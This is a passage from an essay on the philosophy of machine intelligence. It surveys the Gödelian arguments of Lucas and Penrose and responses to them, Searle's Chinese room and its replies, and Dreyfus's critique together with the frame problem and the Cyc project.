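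Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. His theorem does not establish which of these is true.

Penrose accepts that mathematicians might be running a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot recognize, but he finds this far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which our ancestors never faced. He thinks natural selection could more plausibly have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. This is a good argument against a special algorithm for advanced logic but a poor one against computation, because a program can also have general abilities. Engineers, for example,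 train neural networks on some problems and then use them on others.

Penrose also argued that the builders of a mathematical robot would know the procedures that produced it, however complicated the robot was, and could use those procedures to construct the corresponding formal system. Engineers know how today's neural networks are trained and every number in the trained network, but they cannot tell whether the network's mathematical judgments are consistent. Penrose's full argument avoids this problem by having the robots vouch for their own firmest assertions, so it depends on whether a reasoner can trust itself completely.

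Feferman, a logician at Stanford, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that conclusion. He listed technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both agreed that they did not affect the main argument. Feferman's more important objection was that Penrose tied confidence in a system too closely to understanding what its axioms are about. Logicians can also gain confidence in a system by showing that it is consistent if a more trustworthy system is.

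### Fallible people and fallible machines

Gödel's limit applies only to consistent systems, and people make mistakes. Turing answered that a machine may get some questions wrong, but so does every human being. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, and an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its Gödel sentence.

Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by accident and withdraw one of the statements when they notice, while a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. He considered a machine that handles a contradiction by rejecting the statement with the longer proof, but dismissed it as irrational because it would accept a rule of inference on one occasion and refuse it on another. He thought a machine that corrected itself more sensibly would still follow rules, so Gödel's theorem would still apply to it.

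That last step is too quick. A program can judge whether another program runs forever by answering "yes" at first, running the other program, and changing its answer to "no" if that program stops. Its final answer is right in every case, which no machine can achieve if it must never retract an answer. But nobody can tell in general whether a "yes" is final. Mathematicians similarly replaced naive set theory, which had seemed obviously right, after it turned out to be contradictory.

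Penrose said his argument was about what people could perceive in principle, given enough time and with their errors corrected. He granted that it may seem "not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be computational even if this ideal is not. He then asked how mere computers could come as close to the ideal as mathematicians do. But human equivalence means matching actual people, so he had conceded a good deal.

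The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose answered that a table of prepared replies to every possible conversation would be exponentially larger than the person's own memory, and that someone with understanding would have to fill it in. He was right about tables, but his answer doesn't rule out more compact programs.

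### Can a reasoner be certain of its own soundness?

Chalmers thought the argument from "I am *F*" was much better than the earlier ones, but he found a deeper flaw in its assumption that mathematicians know beyond doubt that their own reasoning is sound. His proof, which Daryl McCullough suggested, shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself.

Write *B*(*A*) for "I believe *A*", where belief means complete certainty. Assume that the reasoner can do basic arithmetic, can make simple inferences, and knows these things about itself. Gödel's method then yields a sentence *G* for which the reasoner can prove

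*G* ↔ not *B*(*G*).

If the reasoner believed *G*, it would believe that it believed *G*. It would also infer from *G* that it did not believe *G*, so its beliefs would be contradictory. The reasoner can work this out and conclude that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe *G*, which makes *G* true. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that *G* is true. It then believes *G*, so its beliefs are contradictory.

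The proof does not depend on the reasoner being a computer, so a mind with non-computational powers would have the same problem. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may well be sound but cannot be completely certain of it.

Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner may assert only that particular computations never stop. This restriction allows Gödel sentences but excludes Chalmers's *G*. Penrose described an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no others, and privately trusts itself without contradiction.

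The example shows that self-trust can be harmless, but it does not make the larger argument sound. Suppose a mathematician is *F* and follows Penrose's reasoning. The mathematician concludes "I am not *F*", which is false, so some of the mathematician's trust in human methods of proof was misplaced. A robot programmed to reason the same way would also wrongly conclude that it was not a robot.

### Two formal results from 2025 and 2026

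In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved a theorem that resembles Lucas's argument but claims less. They call an AI system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They proved that no system can be all three at once.

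In the simplest case, *A* is a system that checks whether programs always stop, and *A* itself always finishes running. Consider a program that runs *A* on its own code. If *A* outputs that the program always stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. An accurate *A* cannot output that the program always stops, because the program would then run forever, so the program does stop. People who trust *A* to be accurate can follow this proof that the program stops, but *A* can never output that correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extended the result to systems that use randomness, to planning problems, and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

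The people in the proof have an advantage over *A* because they stand outside it and assume that it is accurate. A second AI system could make the same assumption and solve the problem too. Someone could also write a program that consults an infallible mathematician, who would then be unable to give the right answer about that program. Moravec had teased Penrose similarly with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose called such formulations a travesty, because he was writing about methods that all mathematicians share. Panigrahy and Sharan did not set out to prove that people surpass every machine, and their theorem allows for a human-level system that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do.

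Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026) disputes the common belief that a formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov argues that the formula Con(PA) is a stronger statement than the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA). Con(PA) is a single sentence about every number, and PA's axioms cannot exclude "non-standard" numbers that lie beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. A non-standard number might satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1" without coding a real proof. Artemov instead expresses consistency as an infinite list of statements, one for each ordinary number *n*: "*n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

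PA can prove every statement on this list. More importantly, Artemov gives a computable procedure that constructs the proof for any *n*, and PA can prove that the procedure always works. Given a derivation, the procedure finds an upper bound on the complexity of its formulas and uses a definition of truth that works up to that bound. It then shows that every line of the derivation is true, so no line can be 0 = 1. No single definition of truth within PA covers formulas of every complexity, so the separate proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(PA).

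Artemov says that this dismantles the argument of Lucas and Penrose. It does weaken the popular version, in which people can check their own reasoning and machines cannot. But PA still cannot prove Con(PA) or *G*(PA), so Lucas can still point to a truth that the machine cannot prove. How much the new kind of proof establishes is also debatable. Artemov describes a cheating procedure that passes the same formal test. If *n* does code a proof of 0 = 1, the procedure uses that contradiction to "prove" that *n* doesn't. He excludes such tricks by also requiring a meaningful informal proof, and replies that Gödel's approach needs a similar judgment about which formulas really express consistency.

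### Penrose's proposal about the brain

If people can do something non-computable, some physical process in their brains must be non-computable too. Penrose (1990) expected to find it in a gap in present-day physics. Quantum theory allows a small object to be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. The theory's basic equation never ends a superposition, but anyone who makes a measurement finds one definite state. Penrose thinks gravity is responsible. The states in a superposition have their mass in different places, so by Einstein's theory they correspond to slightly different shapes of space-time. He proposed that such a combination collapses by itself after a time of roughly

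τ ≈ ħ/*E*,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the states. The larger the difference, the sooner the collapse.

With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose located this process in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (**Orch-OR**), a superposition across many microtubules collapses into one arrangement of their proteins, which could change the connections among thousands of neurons at once. Penrose suggested that the resulting arrangement is non-computable.

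The result of collapse cannot simply be random, because a computer can imitate chance. Yet collapse is random in a very similar theory by the physicist Lajos Diósi. Penrose described his own reasons for expecting something non-computable as "far from conclusive". His argument also requires more than he first said, because Gödel's method also applies to an imaginary computer with a device that determines whether any ordinary program will stop, and to still more powerful machines of this type. Penrose accepted that the missing physics would have to go beyond all of these machines, and no known theory does.

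The biology has been in dispute from the start. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland criticized it in 1995, and Penrose and Hameroff replied that parts of their article were factually incorrect. Penrose conceded that he could not yet explain how a quantum state would spread across the gaps between neurons. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that warm surroundings would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while nerve signals take milliseconds. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. In 2020 physicists under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain looked for the faint radiation that Diósi's theory predicts, and ruled out the theory's simplest form. The result counts less directly against Penrose, who never claimed to have a complete theory of the collapse.

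Some evidence links microtubules to consciousness. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic if first given a drug that stabilizes microtubules. But microtubules also give neurons their shape and carry materials within them, so the drug could have acted without any quantum effect.

None of these findings bears on whether the brain does anything non-computable. Long-lasting quantum states in microtubules might make the brain a quantum computer, but Deutsch's result means it could still compute only what a Turing machine can. Chalmers added that even if Penrose's physics could explain unusual behaviour, it would be no clearer why a quantum process should produce experience than why a computation should.

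### What AI proofs do to the argument

In 1995 Feferman agreed with Penrose on one practical point, that mathematicians find proofs by insight and inspiration, not by mechanically searching through all possible proofs. He thought this was something machines "cannot share with us". AI has since proved famous conjectures, and mathematicians have used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

These proofs do not refute Gödel's theorem or even Lucas's argument. If a machine is consistent and follows fixed rules, it still has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Lucas had allowed that machines might surpass people at everything else.

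Penrose is more open to challenge because he expected computers' lack of understanding to limit what they can do. The Riemann hypothesis is also a difficult case for him because it is equivalent to a statement that a particular computation never stops, and his argument relies on statements of that kind. Either proving it took the kind of understanding he had in mind, in which case a computer can have that understanding, or it did not, in which case mathematicians need much less of it than he supposed.

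He can still say that an ideal mathematician could keep recognizing new Gödel sentences forever, but real mathematicians cannot. Chalmers's 1990 commentary *Computing the Thinkable* pointed out that each round of the process requires a more complicated description of all the previous rounds, and that people eventually lose track, just as machines do.

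## Searle's Chinese room

Unlike Penrose, who denied that a computer could do everything a mathematician does, John Searle was willing to suppose that a computer could converse perfectly, but argued that it might still not understand a word. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) directed this argument against what he called **strong AI**, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computer models as tools for studying the mind.

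### The room and the rule book

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could draw such conclusions because it contained a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said that the program understood the stories.

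Searle imagined doing the program's work himself, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing certain ones back. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. The two sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones.

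In the room, Searle does everything the computer does without understanding any Chinese, so he concluded that the computer doesn't understand any either. Critics told him that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, since he understood French less well than English and German less well than French, but he said the computer understood nothing at all. He meant the argument to cover every possible program, because a person could follow any program's rules without knowing what the symbols mean.

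Ten years later, in the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American*, Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* put the argument into axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic). Their rules apply to symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics). A thought about an election is about that election.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
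4. So programs are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

The Chinese room supports the third line, which is the one most disputed. Searle then added that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric motor needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast.

### What Searle did not deny

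Searle thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He regarded it as an open question whether anyone could build a thinking machine from other materials, such as silicon. He thought it logically possible that a computer's hardware could give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but considered the idea scientifically out of the question. Refuting strong AI, the claim that any system running the right program *must* have a mind, would not rule out that some computer has one.

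In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle asks whether a computer can simulate the brain's operations and answers "Yes", citing the Church–Turing thesis. His argument is therefore only about mental equivalence.

In the same address, Searle made the more radical claim that nothing is a computer unless someone interprets it as one. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. He concluded that scientists could never discover that the brain is a computer.

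Chalmers and the philosopher Ned Block replied that a real computer must also be able to respond correctly to inputs other than the ones it receives. If the typist had pressed a different key, a word processor would have displayed a different letter, but nothing in the wall corresponds to that. Searle expected that a stricter definition of computing could exclude walls, but he thought an observer would still have to assign the symbols. Campero and colleagues list this among the questions that still divide philosophers. The reply does seem enough to distinguish laptops from walls, and Searle said that his argument about walls was separate from the Chinese room.

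### Could the whole system understand?

The most common objection is the systems reply. It holds that the man in the room is only one part, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

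John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought this version made the objection clearer. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, compared the man to a computer on which one program runs another. The personality produced by following the rules knows Chinese, even though the man's usual personality doesn't. The philosopher David Cole supported a similar view by imagining personal questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply will not give Searle's height or say what he ate, so if anyone understands the question, it is someone other than Searle.

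Searle called the systems reply, which holds that the room as a whole understands Chinese, an ideology. He wrote that the supposed Chinese speaker knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He added that his own stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

Searle's critics have the stronger logical argument. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't establish that nothing in the situation understands it, and having him memorize the rules doesn't change that. But Searle was right that his critics had given no independent reason to believe in Man2. Their only evidence was the quality of the answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers prove understanding.

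### Would a robot body help?

In the **robot reply**, Schank's colleagues at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match. He added that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough.

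The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that concession. But he replied that Searle had shown only that a little man inside a robot is the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, so other links might still work.

Searle's argument therefore succeeds against strong AI as he defined it, but this hardly limits engineers, who can attach cameras to computers. His answer does not show that a robot cannot understand, because he would have to rule out every causal connection between a computer and the world, and he considered only one.

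### Simulating a Chinese speaker's brain

Others proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They argued that if the speaker understands Chinese, the program must too. Searle replied by imagining that the man in the room operates valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. After he has turned all the right valves, a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He said the simulation copies the pattern of firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

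This is the weakest of his three answers. In the original room, Searle could at least report that he understood no Chinese. Here he relies on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand, but a similar feeling would count against brains. Leibniz had imagined walking through a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Someone walking through an enlarged brain would find nothing that looked like understanding either.

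Searle also never specified which of the brain's causal powers matter. Churchland and Churchland pointed out that an artificial mind presumably wouldn't need all of them, such as the brain's power to smell bad when it rots. In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined gradually replacing a patient's neurons with chips, as Chalmers later did. On Searle's view, the patient would keep talking as before but gradually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this, but he would need to explain what had disappeared and when.

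### The luminous room

The Churchlands' own reply, which appeared in the same issue of *Scientific American*, was that Searle had no right to his third axiom. They invented a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither the same thing as luminance nor enough to produce it.
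4. So electricity and magnetism are neither the same thing as light nor enough to produce it.

To support the third line, a critic of Maxwell waves a magnet about in a dark room, and no light appears. But Maxwell was right. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for human eyes to detect them. The critic has mistaken a limit of human perception for a fact about light. The Churchlands argued that, similarly, people may see no understanding in a slow shuffling of symbols because they don't yet know what understanding consists of.

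Searle replied that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols considered purely as symbols have none, except to bring about the program's next step. If defenders of strong AI appeal to the physics of the machine, they give up their claim that the hardware doesn't matter.

Chalmers later answered this with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can never produce a cake. A program understands nothing while it sits on a shelf, but when it runs, it organizes physical causes. Searle's distinction between symbols and physics doesn't show that functionalists are wrong to think this organization is what matters, though they could be. The Churchlands allowed that the third axiom might be true and said only that Searle could not claim to know it.

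They also agreed with Searle more than their tone suggests. They did not believe that the Chinese room understands Chinese, and they denied that passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in a typed conversation, is sufficient proof of a mind. They doubted symbolic AI because it was slow to recognize objects and to find the relevant piece of knowledge among many, but they did not extend these doubts to artificial networks organized like a brain.

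Searle had tried to block this exception with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one part of a neural network. None of them understands Chinese. The Churchlands replied that no neuron understands English, and that one gym would be far too small, since a fair simulation of a brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that if someone did assemble such a simulation, the sensible default would be to assume that it thinks.

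Searle was right that a single machine working step by step can compute anything a parallel network can. If his argument is sound, it therefore applies to neural networks as well as hand-written rules. The Churchlands' attack on his third axiom is their better defence because, if it succeeded, it would protect both from his argument.

### McCarthy's test

To show that symbols have no meaning of their own, Searle imagined getting bored in the room and deciding that the Chinese symbols stood for chess moves. An onlooker might take them for stock-market predictions. Searle said there was no limit to the number of such interpretations, a claim McCarthy noticed could be tested.

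A long Chinese text on another subject cannot be read as being about the stock market if the interpretation has to be reasonably simple, as cryptographers know from experience. If someone reads the character for "dog" as "IBM", it has to mean IBM every time it appears. Each sentence further restricts what the other characters can mean, so the stock-market reading soon turns into nonsense.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives a way to estimate how soon. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter. The length at which only one solution is likely to make sense is roughly

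(log₂ of the number of possible keys) ÷ (redundancy per letter, in bits).

There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, or about 88 bits. A random letter would carry 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about one, because English is predictable. The redundancy is therefore about 3.7 bits per letter, and 88 ÷ 3.7 gives 24 letters, close to McCarthy's figure of 20. For Chinese, he guessed a few hundred characters at most. That may be too low, since Chinese has thousands of characters, but a long enough conversation would still exceed the length needed.

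McCarthy admitted that someone could invent a language in which a Chinese conversation was a market forecast. The description of that language would be about as long as the conversation and would grow with it. He challenged Searle to take a page of dialogue from a Chinese novel and devise a language in which it was a stock-market prediction.

McCarthy was right about the interpretations, and this removes one of Searle's supports for the third axiom. Searle could still reply that a text with only one sensible reading needn't mean anything to the machine that produced it, just as a stone doesn't understand its inscription even if the inscription has a single correct translation. In notes that follow the letter, McCarthy went further and imagined a scientist who reads the memory of a conversing program and matches parts of it to beliefs and goals. He thought that two very different matchings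 would almost never both explain the program's behaviour. He called it optional whether the program "really has" those beliefs, but added that people have no better basis for attributing beliefs to one another.

### The look-up table

Block raised a different objection to judging minds by behaviour in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). If a typed conversation has a maximum length, the number of possible conversations is finite, and programmers could in principle write down a sensible reply for every point in each of them. A machine that merely searched this list would pass the Turing test, but any intelligence in its answers would belong to the programmers.

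Tim Maudlin used this example in February 2026 against four researchers who had argued in *Nature* that current LLMs have general intelligence. In comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argued that people infer intelligence from behaviour only when they have reason to think that something like human thinking produced it. Shoppers can recognize fruit at a glance, but they would need to look harder if they knew many people were making convincing fakes. Asking how a machine produces its answers is therefore not prejudice.

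The obvious objection, which Penrose had also raised, is that such a table would be impossibly large. If the judge may type a 500-character input on a keyboard with 100 characters, the table needs an entry for each of 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replied that the table's size is irrelevant because the example shows only that good output doesn't logically require intelligence. He added that LLMs prove an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe.

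The logical point is correct, but the further claim about LLMs assumes what Maudlin needed to show. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes. It may have memorized some passages, but it can't contain a table of replies to every conversation. It has to work out most of its answers by methods that apply to many inputs, including new ones, and this is at least part of what people mean by intelligence. Look-up tables are therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss what LLMs do. It doesn't follow that the model understands anything in Searle's sense, since the man in the Chinese room also applies general rules.

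### Trained networks and what is inside them

According to Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, LLMs have fatally undermined Searle's argument. Their fluency alone cannot do that, because Searle assumed perfect fluency. Their statements about their own understanding don't undermine the argument either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT, when questioned in 2024, first said it understood English words and later said it lacked genuine comprehension.

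An important difference between LLMs and Schank's program is that nobody wrote the LLMs' rules by hand. Engineers trained them on enormous amounts of text, and the results often surprise the engineers. But a person with enough time could calculate an LLM's output with pencil and paper from the numbers in the network, without knowing what any of them stood for. They could even carry out the training by hand. If the third axiom is true, it applies to LLMs as much as to Schank's scripts.

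Training matters more in other theories of meaning. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, thought that an internal state has genuine content only if it has the right history, through evolution or learning. Unlike a hand-built program, a trained network might have such a history. Other philosophers hold that a state gets its meaning from its connections to other states in the same system, or from causal links to the things it represents.

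These theories also determine what evidence from inside a model can prove. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They found that the model's internal activity encoded which squares held which pieces. When they altered this activity, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The result resembles what McCarthy's imaginary scientist was looking for, and the activity is hard to reinterpret as a stock-market forecast. For someone who thinks meaning depends on internal structure, the result is direct evidence that the model represents the board.

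The Othello evidence would not have persuaded Searle, because he tied meaning to consciousness. A clerk who worked through the network on paper would produce the same encoded board without knowing that there was a game. Evidence about representations can therefore show how a model gets its answers and rule out mere look-up, but it counts against the third axiom only for people who already accept that the right internal organization could amount to understanding.

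Recent writers disagree about how far such studies can go. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) treats research on how models represent words and sentences as progress towards the larger question, but notes that technical studies seldom address understanding itself. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) argues that an "ambiguity barrier" prevents LLMs from connecting words to definite concepts, so they cannot know what their fluent dialogues mean. This resembles Searle's claim about endless interpretations, and McCarthy's point about long texts counts against it too, at least where the ambiguity is about which pattern of concepts fits the words. But his point doesn't explain how a pattern connects to actual dogs, which is the symbol-grounding problem.

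*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports O'Connor's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot settle whether LLMs take part in language as people do. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the Chinese room more modestly than Searle did, to mark the limits of symbol manipulation, and expressly does not deny that machines could have intelligence comparable to a human's. In October 2026 the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the field as "deeply divided" over whether LLMs understand language.

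### Why Vinge saw an obstacle

When Vinge wrote in 1993, anyone interested in AI would have had trouble avoiding Searle. By 1991, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting him. In *Turing, Searle, and Thought*, a summary of the 1990 exchange for AI researchers, Bourbaki reported that some critics had called Searle a mystic and even a bigot. The most common serious objection was that thinking may not need the kind of mental content Searle had in mind. As a comparison, Bourbaki noted that insulin made artificially is still insulin.

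Searle's conclusion is an obstacle to Vinge's first route, which needs computers that are "awake". If Searle was right, programming alone will never make a computer awake, however well it performs. He told readers of *Scientific American* that computers were not playing that game at all, so it was wrong to think of them as stopped at the 40-yard line, short of the goal. By the same reasoning, no achievement by a computer could count against him, and he had no grounds for predicting that any achievement was out of reach.

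The room could even be superhuman, and its answers would be just as useful though the man inside understands no Chinese. This lack of understanding would matter much more to someone who hoped, as Moravec did, to move a human mind into a machine. If Searle was right, a machine that merely ran a program could talk exactly like that person without having a mind.

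## Common sense, skill and the body

Searle accepted that a program might converse perfectly and denied only that it would understand. Hubert Dreyfus doubted that programmers would ever get that far by writing rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) argued that common sense consists mostly of skills, and that nobody can turn these skills into a list of facts. He admitted that he had no proof that symbolic AI was impossible, but he thought that nearly fifty years of effort had brought it to a dead end.

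### Skill without rules

Dreyfus relied on an account of learning by his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess follows rules about features anyone can recognize, such as how many pieces each side has. With experience, the player starts to notice features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A grandmaster looks at the board and a good move comes to mind almost at once. Dreyfus compared the beginner's rules to training wheels. He saw no reason to think that a grandmaster still uses the rules, just as a cyclist who learned with training wheels does not still use invisible ones.

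This evidence comes from how expertise feels, which may be a poor guide to how it works. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett compared people who study thought by introspection to an audience trying to work out a magician's tricks from their seats. A grandmaster's brain might apply thousands of rules without the grandmaster noticing. Dreyfus answered that his opponents believed in unconscious rules mainly because they could think of no other mechanism, and that neural networks had now provided one.

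Even if Dreyfus was right about grandmasters, a machine might play as well by other means. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions per second. But unlike everyday life, chess has fixed rules and a small board.

*Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus, 1998) uses the example of a children's story in which Janet wants to give Jack a kite for his birthday. Jack already has one, and he will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that the new kite is the one that goes back to the shop. A programmer could add a rule that people do not want two of the same thing, but people are happy to have two dollar bills or two marbles, so the rule needs exceptions. Those exceptions have exceptions too, since somebody may already have too many marbles.

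### The frame problem

AI researchers had met a similar difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in logic. An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows what went wrong. A robot knows that a red chair is in the house, and it has two rules:

1. After you paint an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
2. After you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

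The robot paints the chair blue and carries it into the garden. It can deduce that the chair is in the garden but not that the chair is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour. The programmer has to add two more rules, called frame axioms:

3. Moving an object does not change its colour.
4. Painting an object does not change its place.

Suppose there are *M* actions and *N* properties, and each action changes just one property. The programmer then needs *M* rules about what changes and

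*M*(*N* − 1)

rules about what stays the same. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that makes 99,900 frame axioms. Some of them will also be wrong on occasion, for example when the robot moves the chair into a pot of paint.

Logicians dealt with this by letting a program assume that everything stays the same unless it has evidence of a change. Ordinary logic cannot express such an assumption, because new facts never cancel old conclusions in it. Logicians therefore invented logics in which new facts can do so, and the narrow technical problem is now more or less solved.

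A harder remaining problem is deciding what a program should reconsider. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too, but the teapot doesn't. The empty space on the shelf matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard but not if it is making tea.

Dennett illustrated this with three imaginary robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

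Dreyfus thought that extra rules about relevance would make the problem worse. A program can use the rules for birthday parties only if it has recognized a birthday party, and for that it needs another rule to pick out the features of the scene that matter. That rule requires a further rule, and so on without end. He also noted that a program takes longer to find a fact as its store of facts grows, while people who know more about a subject usually find what they need more easily.

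Defenders of symbolic AI could reply that people also overlook consequences, so a robot can stop thinking early and accept some mistakes. This is a sensible standard for human equivalence, but the programmer still has to decide when the robot should stop.

### Writing the facts down anyway

Douglas Lenat thought that earlier researchers had simply not written down enough common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter it into a computer by hand. He hoped that about a million statements would be enough for the program to start learning by itself in the mid-1990s, partly by reading. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that the million statements were in place after 100 person-years of work. One statement was that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Cyc treated most statements as true by default and only in certain contexts. For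 example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except during heart surgery.

Lenat and Marcus (2023) explained this kind of reasoning with an example in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Someone asks whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program has statements that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. It combines these to conclude that the person is probably smiling, and it can show every step of its reasoning.

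The difficulty was finding the few useful statements among what became tens of millions. Cyc had a general-purpose theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat's team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and about 2013 they quietly switched it off. By then Cyc depended on specialized reasoning modules, of which it eventually had over 1,100. One solved quadratic equations, and another answered questions about chains of location, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. If Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote a new module from the answer. Lenat did find ways to retrieve relevant facts quickly, but his staff had to work them out one kind of problem at a time, which is close to what Dreyfus had predicted.

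MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Doug Lenat's Cyc was ready for use after 31 years. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) judged the project a failure that had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs, was kinder in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, written after Lenat's death. He wrote that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, even if they do it differently from Cyc.

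### Many methods, no model, or a link to the senses

Marvin Minsky blamed the trouble on the search for one best method. In 1991 he pointed out that two armchairs of the same shape are equally good to sit in but may differ greatly in weight or price. What counts as similar depends on the goal, so he wanted programs to store several kinds of description of the same thing and switch when one failed. He described the problem of relevance well, but his proposal still needed a "manager" that knew when to switch. Present-day AI agents, which combine an LLM with search engines and calculators, somewhat resemble his proposal, except that the LLM learns when to use each tool.

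Rodney Brooks wanted to do without the store of facts altogether. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He built them in layers that ran in parallel, each connecting the robot's sensors directly to its movements. One layer might avoid obstacles while another made the robot wander. If somebody moved a chair, the robot sensed it in its new place and had no internal map to correct.

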